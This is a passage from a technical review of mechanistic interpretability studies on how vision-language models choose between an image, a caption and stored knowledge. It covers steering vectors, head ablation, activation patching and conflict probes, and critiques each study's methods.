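If the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 60% and "soccer" 0.3%, p is about 0.995. In cases where a model passed all three stages, it completed the sentence correctly 93% to 98% of the time when p was below 0.99 and 90% to 96% when p was higher. The largest difference was in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B, which made one error in 43 cases at the lower values of p and ten in 99 at the higher values. A difference of this size could be due to chance in any one model, but all five models were less accurate when p was higher.

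The researchers then reworded sentences to make the wrong word less likely, for example by changing "holding up to her" to "holding in front of her". Such rewording could correct the completion without changing the answers to the first three stages. They selected 100 pairs per model to demonstrate this effect, so the pairs do not show how often it occurs. Overall, most models that passed all three stages also completed the sentence correctly. The results give only modest support to the idea that a model reads the picture correctly but then follows the text when completing the sentence. They also do not locate the failure in the network, because the stages are questions put to the model and need not match steps in its computation.

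### Steering the preference

If a model represents its preference for image or text as a direction in its activations, researchers can change the preference without knowing which heads or MLPs produce it. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) first measured the preferences of 20 open models and GPT-4o mini on 2,000 conflicts between a photograph and a passage. All the models could answer more than 95% of the questions from either source alone. Most preferred the text, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned towards the image. When LLaVA-1.5-7B followed one of the two sources, it followed the image 13.4% of the time. Larger models in the same family followed the image more often.

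To find a direction u, the researchers averaged the activations at the last token position under an instruction to use the text (x_text) and subtracted the average under an instruction to use the image. The difference was largest and most consistent in layers 20 to 23, so they steered there. They multiplied u by

w = mean(‖x_text‖ / ‖u‖)

and added the result at every token position while the model wrote its answer, or subtracted it to favour the image.

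The formula makes the steering vector wu as long as the average x_text activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation it is added to, the sum is about 1.41 times as long as the original. The next normalisation would shrink it back, leaving the original content at about 71% of its former strength. This is a very large change, and the researchers found that larger weights could produce repetitive and meaningless text. Using this weight avoids a search for the best strength, but it doesn't keep the activations within their usual range.

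These are the shares of all answers that followed the desired source:

| Model and desired source | Original | Instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Four examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 55.6% | 61.1% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 53.1% | 49.8% | 57.1% |

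Steering beat every prompting method, but only by 2.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL. Even with steering, Qwen2-VL followed the image in less than half the cases. On a separate test with misleading passages, steering raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 6.0% to 18.4%.

The layers used for steering are not necessarily where the model makes its choice. Activations usually grow in magnitude with depth, so a larger absolute difference in layers 20 to 23 could partly reflect this growth. Because the direction comes from two different instructions, it may also represent what the prompt requests. Adding it would then work like a strong instruction and might not change whatever gives the model its default preference. The researchers show that steering increases attention to the text two layers later, but they illustrate this with only one example.

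In the workshop paper on CLEVR-CONFLICT, a fixed vector can also push the models towards either the image or the text. Both studies therefore show that the answer can move in either direction without retraining.

### Heads, MLPs and depth

The intervention studies give different locations for what look like similar choices:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
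| Hua and colleagues | Attention heads at the last token position | Layers 11, 13 and 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL |
| *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* | Attention heads | Most strongly in layer 0, with weaker effects up to layer 17 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Attention heads | Middle and later layers of five models |
| *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* | MLP sublayers | Middle layers in LLaVA-v1.6, late layers in Qwen2.5-VL |
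| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Residual stream | Layers 20 to 23 |

Three of the studies searched only for important heads, so they could not have found an important MLP. The best current interpretation is that both matter. Attention brings the caption's claim to the last token position, where MLPs can then strengthen one answer. When the image contradicts stored knowledge instead of a caption, Lietzow and colleagues found that the answer depended on a small set of heads and that few MLPs had an effect. No such comparison of heads and MLPs supports a similar conclusion for captions.

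Much of the disagreement about depth probably comes from differences in method. Hua and colleagues changed heads only at the last token position, so their experiment would not detect a head in layer 0 that copies a number from one word of the prompt to another. The counting study could detect such a head but might miss the later component that chooses between the two counts.

Whether a model follows the image or the text depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Qwen2.5-VL followed the image in 80.7% of the CLEVR-CONFLICT cases but reported only 34.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when their captions were false. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so weak image evidence may be part of the reason. LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image in Hua and colleagues' tests but the text in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' tests. Models also differ on the same task, as LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL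 behaved in opposite ways on the same CLEVR-CONFLICT data.

The task also limits which kinds of head researchers can identify. Jiang and colleagues never asked their models to report the false premise, so a resisting head might favour the image under any instruction, or it might be a router that favours whichever source the question asks about. Repeating their analysis with a question such as "What object does the prompt mention?" would distinguish the two, because an image head would push against the requested answer while a router would support it.

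## Choosing between an image and stored knowledge

Stored knowledge is in the model's weights, so researchers can't weaken it by rewriting a caption. They study its conflicts with images mostly by changing the image, or by asking the model to answer from one source or the other.

### Two questions about a recoloured object

To build the dataset Visual-Counterfact, Golovanevsky and colleagues needed objects with one widely known colour. They took objects for which at least 30% of participants in an earlier survey had named the same colour, and used GPT-4o to find more. They then collected photographs on white backgrounds and changed each object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They chose a new colour to which LLaVA-NeXT assigned a low probability for that object, and avoided colours close to the original, such as orange for a red object. For size, they paired objects whose real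 sizes differ by a factor of at least ten and made the smaller one larger in the picture. The first version has 575 pairs of colour pictures and 877 pairs of size pictures. Later studies use fewer than 500 of the colour pairs.

The researchers asked three models with about 7 billion parameters "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?", using both the original and the recoloured pictures. The first version of their paper gives these accuracies:

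| Model | "This", original | "This", recoloured | "Most", original | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

When the question was about the picture, recolouring the object lowered the models' accuracy by at most about 4 points. The remaining errors were mostly disagreements over shades, such as gold and orange, and nearly as many occurred with ordinary pictures. When the question was about strawberries in general, recolouring lowered accuracy by 40 to 46 points. The drop was larger for size, with Qwen2-VL's accuracy falling from 96.6% to 23.2%.

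On these tasks, the picture interferes with stored knowledge much more than the reverse, possibly because users who attach a picture normally want the model to use it. Training on such examples could encourage a model to answer from the picture even when the question is general.

### Changes of lead between layers

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to track the probabilities of the two answers across the network's layers. When LLaVA-NeXT was given a recoloured picture and the "most" question, the stored answer became more probable in the middle to late layers, but the picture's answer overtook it in the final layers. With the "this" question, the picture's answer was clearly ahead by the middle layers, although the stored answer still became slightly more probable for a few layers. They conclude that models rely on stored knowledge first and that the picture overrides it later.

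The paper's counts support this sequence for LLaVA-NeXT but hardly for the other two models. With the "most" question, the lead changed at least once in 58% of LLaVA-NeXT's colour examples, compared with 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's. In the rest, the answer that started ahead stayed ahead. In the Janus-Pro examples where the lead changed, it passed from the picture to stored knowledge more often (0.69 times per example) than the other way (0.50 times).

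To steer the models, the researchers then kept the recoloured picture fixed and subtracted the average last-token activation under the "most" question from the average under the "this" question. Adding this difference in several neighbouring layers pushed the answer towards the picture, and subtracting it pushed the answer towards stored knowledge. In the published version of the paper, Golovanevsky and colleagues report that steering moved 99.3% of colour answers and 80.8% of size answers from stored knowledge to the picture. The first version reports lower figures for this direction (92.5% and 74.6%). It also reports that steering in the opposite direction succeeded for an average of about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers.

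Since both directions use the same vector with opposite signs, the unequal results suggest that it is easier to push a model towards the picture than away from it. But the researchers tested each direction on questions that the model had originally got wrong, so the two groups contain different examples, and one group may have been easier to change. Steering with the vector also increased LLaVA-NeXT's attention to the image much more than the question it came from, where changing "most" to "this" increased attention by 13%. This is probably because the researchers added the vector in several layers in a row.

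### Heads that favour common sense or the picture

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* looks for the attention heads involved and uses a wider range of conflicts. Its dataset, WHOOPS-AHA!, is based on WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 pictures of implausible scenes. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, such as the one about the howling wolf, that would have an ordinary ending without the picture. GPT-4o also listed endings that fit common sense and endings that fit the picture.

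The researchers tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. For each model, they chose the common-sense ending with the highest probability from text alone and the picture-based ending with the highest probability when the picture was present. They dropped ambiguous examples where the picture-based ending was already more probable without the picture, leaving 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma3. With the picture present, the common-sense ending was more probable in 27% of LLaVA-NeXT's examples and 24% of Gemma3's.

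The prompt doesn't tell the model which source to use, so this comparison comes closer to measuring its default preference than a question containing "this" or "most" does. However, the comparison is slightly biased towards the picture, because the researchers chose one ending for its probability with the picture and the other for its probability without it.

To find which components favoured each ending, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every attention sublayer, MLP sublayer and attention head at the last token position. From about layer 15 of LLaVA-NeXT onwards, the attention sublayers increasingly favoured the picture's ending. The MLP sublayers more often favoured the common-sense ending, most strongly in the final layer. The researchers then ranked the heads by how often each gave the common-sense ending the higher logit, and selected the top 20 (the common-sense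 heads) and the bottom 20 (the picture heads). On average, the common-sense heads favoured the common-sense ending in 85% of examples, compared with 15% for the picture heads.

The 40 heads make up 3.9% of the heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 5.2% of those in Gemma3. The researchers chose 40 because it produced a large effect without disrupting the model, so the number does not measure how many heads take part. In LLaVA-NeXT, the picture heads placed about 60% of their attention on the image, and the common-sense heads placed just under 30%. The average for all heads was 22%, so the common-sense heads also attended to the image more than average.

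The intervention changed attention weights at the last token position. In the picture heads, the researchers scaled the weights on image tokens, and in the common-sense heads, they scaled the weights on text tokens:

a(image) → (1 − λ) · a(image)

a(text) → (1 + λ) · a(text)

A positive λ therefore favours common sense, and a negative one favours the picture. With λ = 0.5, for example, a picture head's attention to the image would fall from 60% to 30%. The attention weights then no longer sum to one, so the intervention changes the size of a head's output as well as its content.

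In LLaVA-NeXT, the intervention raised the share of examples with the common-sense ending ahead from 27% to 74%, and reversing it lowered the share to 16%. In Gemma3, the share rose to 83% from a baseline that the paper gives here as 18%. Applying the same change to 100 random heads had little effect, so the result depends on which heads are changed. But the researchers changed both groups at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the common-sense ending came out ahead because the first group added support for it or because the second group passed on less information from the image.

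The model might use the picture heads whenever it needs information from an image. To check this, the researchers reduced these heads' attention to the image on POPE. Accuracy did not change, although removing the whole image reduced it to chance. They conclude that the model uses these heads only when the image conflicts with its stored knowledge. The evidence does not establish this, because POPE requires "yes" or "no" answers, while the researchers selected the heads for raising the logits of words such as "sun". If the heads name things in any picture, reducing their attention to the image could still leave POPE accuracy unchanged. Asking the model to name an object in an ordinary picture would be a better control.

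The picture heads attend to the object that contradicts common sense. Deleting the 10% to 30% of patches they attended to most raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of common-sense endings sharply, and the share levelled off at around 80% with more deletions. Deleting random patches had little effect. In 20 of the pictures, the researchers outlined the contradictory object. In Gemma3, the picture heads' median attention per patch was 4.4 times as high inside the outline as outside it, compared with 0.9 times for random heads. Colour and object evidence therefore seems to pass directly from the patches to the last token position late in the network, which matches what Salazar and colleagues found when models name an object.

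### Patching between two questions

Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching and ablation to study how five models handle pictures of 467 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. For each picture, one prompt asked what colour the object is "here" and another asked what colour it is "usually". The models answered the "usually" question correctly 92% to 96% of the time with the original pictures, but only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time with the recoloured ones.

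The rest of their analysis uses only the examples for which a model answered both questions correctly with the recoloured picture, which were 16% to 45% of the total. This ensures that the two runs give different answers, as patching requires. The experiments therefore show how a model succeeds in giving the stored answer, but exclude the more common case in which it was asked for the stored answer and gave the picture's.

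The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token position from the "here" run into the "usually" run, one layer at a time, and then did the reverse. At least 80% of the rise in the restoration score occurred in a band of 7 to 16 layers that started 52% to 76% of the way up the network.

Copying the last position's state from the "here" run flipped half the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying it from the "usually" run. After a copy from the "usually" run, the remaining layers of the "here" run often restored "blue", but after a copy in the other direction, the remaining layers of the "usually" run did not restore "red". In LLaVA-NeXT and the smaller PaliGemma, copying from the "usually" run flipped half the answers only at the very last layer, where such a patch always succeeds.

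Lietzow and colleagues then patched single attention heads and gave each head two restoration scores, one for each direction. They used principal component analysis to find the line along which these pairs of scores varied most, and selected the heads that were more than two standard deviations from the average along it. Promoting heads, at one end of the line, move the answer towards the source run in both directions, while suppressing heads, at the other end, move it away.

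Both groups together made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. This figure owes a lot to the cutoff, since 4.6% of the values in any normal distribution are more than two standard deviations from the average. Better evidence that only a few heads matter comes from what happened when the researchers set the outputs of the promoting heads to zero:

| Model | "Usually" correct, recoloured | Examples analysed | Promoting heads | Knowledge answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
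|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 17.7% | 73 | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.7% | 212 | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 21.7% | 80 | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 32.4% | 121 | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 44.6% | 177 | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, removing nine heads switched 62 of the 73 correct "usually" answers to the picture's colour, but changed only one "here" answer. Although the paper has no control in which random heads are removed, general damage would be unlikely to spare the "here" answers so consistently. Removing the suppressing heads also flipped at most 19.2% of the knowledge answers.

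This function is spread across more heads in some models than in others. Removing only head 7 in layer 15 of PaliGemma-3B flipped 58.7% of the knowledge answers, whereas removing any single head in Qwen2.5-VL-7B flipped at most 9.4%. Of the Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers that flipped when the whole group of heads was removed, 85.5% stayed the same no matter which single head was removed.

The researchers describe the promoting heads as both necessary and sufficient for knowledge answers. The ablation shows that the group is necessary. As evidence of sufficiency, they cite patches of single heads that flipped 26.9% to 74.0% of answers. But those patches copied a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run, which breaks a knowledge answer instead of producing one. Patching single heads from the "usually" run into the "here" run could produce a knowledge answer, but it flipped between 0%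 and 2.6% of answers. The whole group might be sufficient, but testing that would require patching all of its heads together.

MLP sublayers mattered less than attention heads in most models. Removing the selected sublayers flipped 11% to 29% of knowledge answers in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing three MLP sublayers flipped 74.0%, close to the figure for its promoting heads. Lietzow and colleagues think that MLPs amplify stored knowledge after the heads have determined which source the model uses. Their experiment may underestimate the MLPs' effect because it removed MLP outputs only at the last token position. Research on text-only models suggests that MLPs add facts about an object at the word that names it. If the MLPs add "red" at the word "strawberry", these ablations would not remove it.

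### Routing heads and writing heads

The promoting and suppressing heads seem to have two roles. A few, mostly in late layers, change the answer's logits directly, and the researchers call these writing heads. When they applied the logit lens to the difference between a writing head's outputs under the two questions, the picture's colour was among the 20 highest-scoring words in more than 80% of examples. They call the other selected heads, mostly in earlier layers, routing heads.

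In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put on average 0.19 to 0.24 more of their attention on the image for the "here" question than for the "usually" question, where they drew more on the text. In the two PaliGemma models, the image's share of attention stayed between 0.5 and 0.9 for both questions, so the change in the heads' outputs must have come from different information at the positions they attended to, or from attention to different parts of the image.

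Lietzow and colleagues use "routing" more loosely than Hua and colleagues, whose router heads had to increase answers from whichever source the prompt requested. Lietzow and colleagues apply the term to selected heads that don't write a colour word. Showing that these heads direct the later heads that do write one would require path patching.

It is also unclear whether the promoting heads supply the stored colour from prior knowledge, as the paper says, or suppress the picture's colour. Suppose a head lowers the logit of "blue" by 2 under the "usually" question and leaves "red" alone. Removing it would shift the gap between the two colours by 2 in favour of "blue", as would removing a head that raises "red" by 2. The test for writing heads cannot distinguish these accounts, because the picture's colour stands out in the difference whether a head adds it under "here" or subtracts it under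 "usually". Reporting the two logits separately would show which account is right.

### Whether vision is the default

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default and need a few heads to override it. The ablation results fit this conclusion, but the researchers found the promoting heads by changing only the question, which also picks out heads that merely follow the instruction. Removing such heads would make the model ignore the word "usually" and answer as if asked about the picture.

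A repeat of the experiment used 42 pictures from WHOOPS!, with questions that again contrasted "here" with a general case. One picture shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the competing answers are "sand" and "snow". Only 17 to 33 examples per model were usable. The selection procedure again picked out 66 of the 74 promoting heads found with colours, including all 12 in PaliGemma-10B. Removing the promoting heads flipped 38% to 59% of knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of image answers. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT, where 8 of 21 knowledge answers and 3 of 21 image answers flipped.

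This shows that the heads are not specific to colour, but it does not rule out the instruction-following explanation. Heads that respond to a request for general knowledge should matter as much for snow as for strawberries.

A more informative check kept the question fixed and changed the picture. This should find heads that carry the colour from the image. The researchers ran the selection again on the new scores and removed the promoting heads that it found:

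| Model | Knowledge answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 25.7% | 1.8% |

Lietzow and colleagues note that the 1.8% to 40.6% of image answers that flipped is still well below the 68% to 96% of knowledge answers that flipped in the main experiment, and they take this as support for the view that image answers are more robust. But in three of the five models, removing the newly selected heads flipped more image answers than knowledge answers, the reverse of the earlier pattern. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it flipped 40.6% of the image answers and almost none of the knowledge answers. The comparison used to choose the heads therefore partly determines which kind of answer looks fragile.

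Image answers could also be robust for reasons other than a default. If dozens of heads carry the picture's colour to the last token position, the rest can compensate for losing a few. The researchers also intervened only at that position, so colour evidence that had already reached the question words was still available.

Flip rates also depend on how far ahead an answer was before the heads were removed. Suppose "red" leads by 2 logits under "usually" and "blue" leads by 8 under "here". If removing the heads lowers the leading answer by 3 logits in each case, the first answer flips and the second does not, even though the effect is the same. Narrow leads are plausible for the "usually" question, given how often the models get it wrong. The paper reports that removing single heads lowered the stored answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but it gives no matching figure for the "here" question. The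 restoration scores are better evidence for the default than the flip rates, because they avoid this problem by measuring each patch against the full distance between the two runs, and because they rose earlier when the patch came from the "here" run.

Models may favour the image by default only when the relevant detail is easy to see. They can read the colour of a single object on a white background without counting or comparing anything. Li and colleagues also asked about number and weight, and their original models gave the stored answer more often than the one shown in the picture. A general default towards vision would not explain this result. A preference that depends on the strength of the evidence, as in the cue-combination rule, fits better.

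To separate instruction-following from the handling of conflict, Lietzow and colleagues propose the four-condition design described earlier. For a banana, let E(blue) be the change in the lead of "yellow" over "blue" that a head causes when the question switches from "here" to "usually" and the picture shows a blue banana. Let E(yellow) be the same quantity for a yellow banana. The design then looks at

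I = E(blue) − E(yellow)

which is about zero for a head that only follows the instruction. Researchers would have to measure these effects in logits, because the restoration score is unstable when both questions lead to the same answer, as they do for the yellow banana.

A positive I would not by itself show that a head compares the image with stored knowledge. For example, a head might weaken all image evidence by a third whenever the question contains "usually". If the picture adds 3 logits to whichever colour it shows, this head takes 1 logit away from "blue" with the blue banana, so E(blue) is +1. With the yellow banana, it takes 1 logit away from "yellow", so E(yellow) is −1. I is then 2, although the head did the same thing both times. A head that acts only when the picture contradicts stored knowledge would have an effect with the blue banana and none with the yellow one. Reporting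 both effects as well as their difference would distinguish the two kinds of head.

### Why last-token patching works in one study and fails in another

These results seem to contradict those of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who described stored knowledge overriding the image and found that patching the last token flipped 0% to 1% of answers. Both studies used recoloured objects from Visual-Counterfact, and some of their models came from the same families.

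Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about the object in the picture and wanted to explain answers such as "yellow" for a blue banana. Lietzow and colleagues mainly studied the reverse error, in which a model asked for the usual colour answers "blue". Both errors can occur in one model, but the second was much more common in the five models that Lietzow and colleagues tested. Recolouring lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 points on the "here" question, about the colour in the picture, and by 40 to 77 points on the "usually" question, about the usual colour. Even if stored knowledge overrides the image in some answers about the picture, this accounts for a small share of the errors on this dataset.

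Neither study patched examples where the model had made such an error. Lietzow and colleagues excluded those examples, and the answers that flipped in the other study had originally been correct. It is therefore unknown whether the promoting heads are also responsible when a model asked about a blue banana answers "yellow". Removing these heads in those cases would show whether the answer changes to "blue".

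The patching results differ because the researchers changed different inputs between runs and patched different layers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues changed the picture, so the difference between their runs started at the image tokens and reached the last token only after attention heads had copied the colour information there. They patched a single layer close to the crossover, which was probably too early. In their main experiment, Lietzow and colleagues changed only the question, so the difference started in the text, close to the last token.

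The most direct evidence comes from the check in which Lietzow and colleagues changed the picture, because it combines the other study's kind of comparison with patches at every layer. Patching the last token restored the source run's answer, with most of the rise in a band of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way up the network. Last-token patching can therefore detect image evidence in these models if researchers apply it at a late enough layer.

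Depth is only part of the explanation. When only the question changed, copying the last token's state from the "here" run at layer 12, about 40% of the way through the model, flipped half of LLaVA-NeXT's answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched their version of LLaVA-NeXT at roughly the same depth with almost no effect. At that layer, the last token apparently already carries information about which source the answer should come from, but not enough about the colour in the picture to change the answer.

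## Whether detection and resolution are separate mechanisms

The studies in the last two sections scored nearly all their interventions by the model's answer, so they show which heads can change the source the answer follows, but not whether those heads also detect the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues argue that detection and resolution are distinct mechanisms. Their evidence, from LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the coloured shapes, is where attention changes and how the conflict signal varies with the model's confidence.

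### Attention that changes with conflict and with choice

The researchers measured each head's attention from the final token to the caption's colour word and to the image tokens. To study detection, they subtracted the average for inputs without a conflict from the average for conflicting inputs. To study resolution, they used only conflicting inputs and compared cases where the answer followed the image with cases where it followed the caption. A head that gives the colour word 30% of its attention under conflict and 10% otherwise, regardless of the answer, would show a difference only in the first comparison.

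Both kinds of change were concentrated in a few heads, mostly after layer 15 of 28, and the two groups of heads hardly overlapped. The change in attention to the colour word, summed over the heads in each layer, peaked in an earlier layer for detection than for resolution. Nguyen and colleagues present this in the paper as correlational evidence that the two can "likely" be disentangled. They go further on their conference poster, describing a pipeline in which the model first detects the conflict and then resolves it.

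Attention weights don't show what a head causes. The conflict probe was already accurate at layer 10, so heads that change only after layer 15 cannot have created the signal it read there. They may respond to that signal, or to something else that differs between the groups. The resolution heads could also reflect a choice that the model has already made. For example, a later head may attend to the word "red" because "red" is already ahead at the last position. The shapes also vary in size, so if the model follows the caption more often when the shape is small, a head that responds to size would look like a resolution head.

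The lack of overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, because two random sets of 20 from the roughly 350 heads above layer 15 would share only about one head. Noisy selection could therefore produce two separate groups even if the same heads handled both detection and resolution. Repeating each selection on different examples would help test this. When Jiang and colleagues did so for heads that drive or resist a false premise, the top 30 overlapped by 80% for driving heads and 65% for resisting heads. If the detection and resolution groups were each that stable and still hardly overlapped, noisy selection would be an unlikely explanation.

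An earlier peak also doesn't imply a separate mechanism. A single process that gathers both colours, compares them and then favours one would show changes related to the conflict before those related to the answer.

The two groups may also overlap more in other kinds of conflict. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* claims, on weak evidence, that its choosing heads matter only under conflict. If that is true, comparing conflicting and agreeing inputs would also identify those heads.

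### The conflict signal and the model's confidence

Nguyen and colleagues also compared the probe's estimate of the probability of conflict with a measure of the model's confidence:

c = P(image answer) − P(caption answer)

A value of c near 1 or −1 means the model strongly favours one source, and a value near 0 means it is undecided. When the probe's estimate was high, the model ranged from undecided to strongly favouring either source. The researchers conclude that the signal does not tightly determine the choice, so the two mechanisms can be decoupled.

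This rules out a model in which signal strength alone determines the answer, but few plausible models work that way. Knowing that two sources disagree does not indicate which one to follow. A network could use a detector to start a careful comparison of the picture and the caption, and its answer would still depend on the evidence. The probe's training labels were also 1 for every conflict, so an accurate probe will give high estimates for nearly all conflicts, whatever the model answers.

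However, the average estimate was highest when c was near 0, and it fell and became more variable as c approached 1 or −1. Nguyen and colleagues take this as further evidence that detection and resolution can operate separately. But if the two were fully independent, confidence should not predict the signal at all.

A single process could produce this pattern. Let a be the strength of the evidence for the image's colour at some layer and b the strength for the caption's colour. Suppose the choice depends on the difference, a − b, and the conflict signal on the product, ab. These are related by

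ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²] / 4

For a given total, the product of the two strengths, a and b, is largest when they are equal. It is 0.25 when both are 0.5, but only 0.09 when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, where the model strongly favours the image. The signal therefore weakens as the model becomes more confident, because signal and confidence both depend on a and b. The probe may also be detecting the model's indecision rather than the disagreement between image and text.

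The extra variation could come from the probe's output scale. Its logistic function turns raw scores between 4 and 6 into probabilities between 0.98 and 1.00, but scores between 0 and 2 into probabilities between 0.50 and 0.88. The same spread in raw scores therefore looks much larger when the average score is lower. Plotting the raw scores would show whether the signal itself becomes more variable.

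All this evidence comes from one model, and a model that nearly always follows one source may work differently. The test images were also simple shapes, so it is unclear whether the same heads would respond to a misleading note beside an X-ray.

### Why the answer is not enough

Researchers would normally test whether detection and resolution are separate by intervening on the model, but they can't tell from a changed answer whether the intervention affected detection or only resolution. An intervention could also erase the conflict signal completely without changing the answer, and a researcher who recorded only answers would wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

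Nguyen and colleagues propose using the conflict probe as a second outcome. The probe would measure each intervention's effect on detection, and the answer would measure its effect on resolution. Because the probe needs labelled examples, they also want a measure that does not depend on labels. They left the causal experiments to future work.

### Choosing without a detector

Resolution may not need detection. In the cue-combination rule of Barua and colleagues, the sign of a weighted sum of text and image terms determines the answer, and no step tests whether the terms agree.

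The sum also discards information that a detector would need. With equal weights and no prior preference, text evidence of 5 and image evidence of −5 add up to 0, and so do 0.1 and −0.1. In the first case, two strong sources contradict each other, and in the second, neither source is informative. A model that only has to pick a colour can treat the two cases alike. To write "the caption contradicts the picture" in the first and "I can't tell" in the second, it needs a quantity other than the sum, such as the product of the two terms, which is −25 and −0.01 respectively. On this view, detection matters for hedging and for reporting the conflict, and errors in choosing a source give little evidence about whether a model can detect one.

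The argument depends on the additive rule describing how the model works as well as how it behaves. Barua and colleagues offer the rule as an account of the computation but do not identify the components that carry it out. They note that attention can mix the two sources in any layer. A network could detect the conflict, compare the sources and still produce preferences that look like a sum.

It also assumes that the fitted weights do not themselves depend on detection. Barua and colleagues measured the text evidence with the text alone, where no image could trigger a detector, but fitted the weights to conflicting pairs. A detector that halved the influence of the text whenever the two disagreed, however slightly, would therefore appear as a text weight of 0.5. The interaction term could still be close to zero, because the detector would act in almost the same way across the test cases.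 The near-zero interaction is evidence against a discount that grows with the strength of the conflict. Fitting the weights to agreeing pairs as well would test for a constant discount, since the text weight should rise towards 1 on those pairs if there is one.

Finally, the additive rule leaves some of the variation unexplained, nearly a third of it in Gemma3-4B. A detector that affects only a few unusual cases could account for some of this. The rule can explain most of the choices measured so far without a detector, but that does not show that the models do not use one.

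### Context against memory in text-only models

Researchers had earlier studied a similar question in text-only models, where a passage in the prompt (the context) can contradict a fact stored in the model's weights (its memory). In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) paired each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted the model's stored answer. In Llama3-8B, a probe at the last token position could not distinguish the two kinds of prompt in the early layers, but its accuracy rose to about 90% in later layers, peaking around layers 13 and 14. A second probe, trained only on conflicts, predicted whether the model would answer from context or memory, and its accuracy peaked at layer 16. The researchers infer that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict.

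As in LLaVA-OneVision, the conflict probe became less accurate on attention outputs in later layers. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for two stages, because the peaks are only two or three layers apart and the second probe improved gradually from the first layer. The contradicting passages in the main dataset were also made by swapping one name for another, which can make a passage read oddly, and the first probe might partly detect that oddness. A control that swaps names in passages about facts the model hasn't learned would help test this, because those passages can read oddly without contradicting the model's memory.

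Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, describe a mechanism with no detector. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", they found memory heads that retrieve "Paris" and context heads that retrieve "Rome", both in the later layers of GPT-2 XL. In their account, the conflict arises at the last token, where these two streams of information merge. Removing context heads raised the average use of memory in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. This resembles the additive rule, in which each group of heads would supply one term. However, the researchers selected heads for their effect on the answer, so they would have missed a detector that affects only whether the model reports a problem.

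Later research complicates the division between memory heads and context heads. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph supporting the same false claim. In Gemma-2b, two of the four most influential heads had opposite effects in the two cases. Removing one of them raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Removals also interfered with each other. With the paragraph, removing the three best heads raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Citing these results, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) warns that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. Choosing heads found with short captions might likewise have a different role with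 longer passages.

The most recent of these studies, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026), shows that a signal unrelated to disagreement can influence the choice. The researchers changed only the authority of a false claim, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They found a direction for authority using prompts in which context and memory agreed, so the direction could not have come from a conflict. They then swapped the activations' values along this direction between high-authority and low-authority versions of conflicting prompts, over eight layers.

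Each swap moved the models, on average, 15% to 34% of the way to the other condition in how often they followed the context. Adding the effects of swapping both ways gives a score of 30% to 68%, where a complete exchange would score 200%. Random directions had almost no effect. The result fits a model that weights each source by its apparent reliability, without needing to detect whether the sources disagree.

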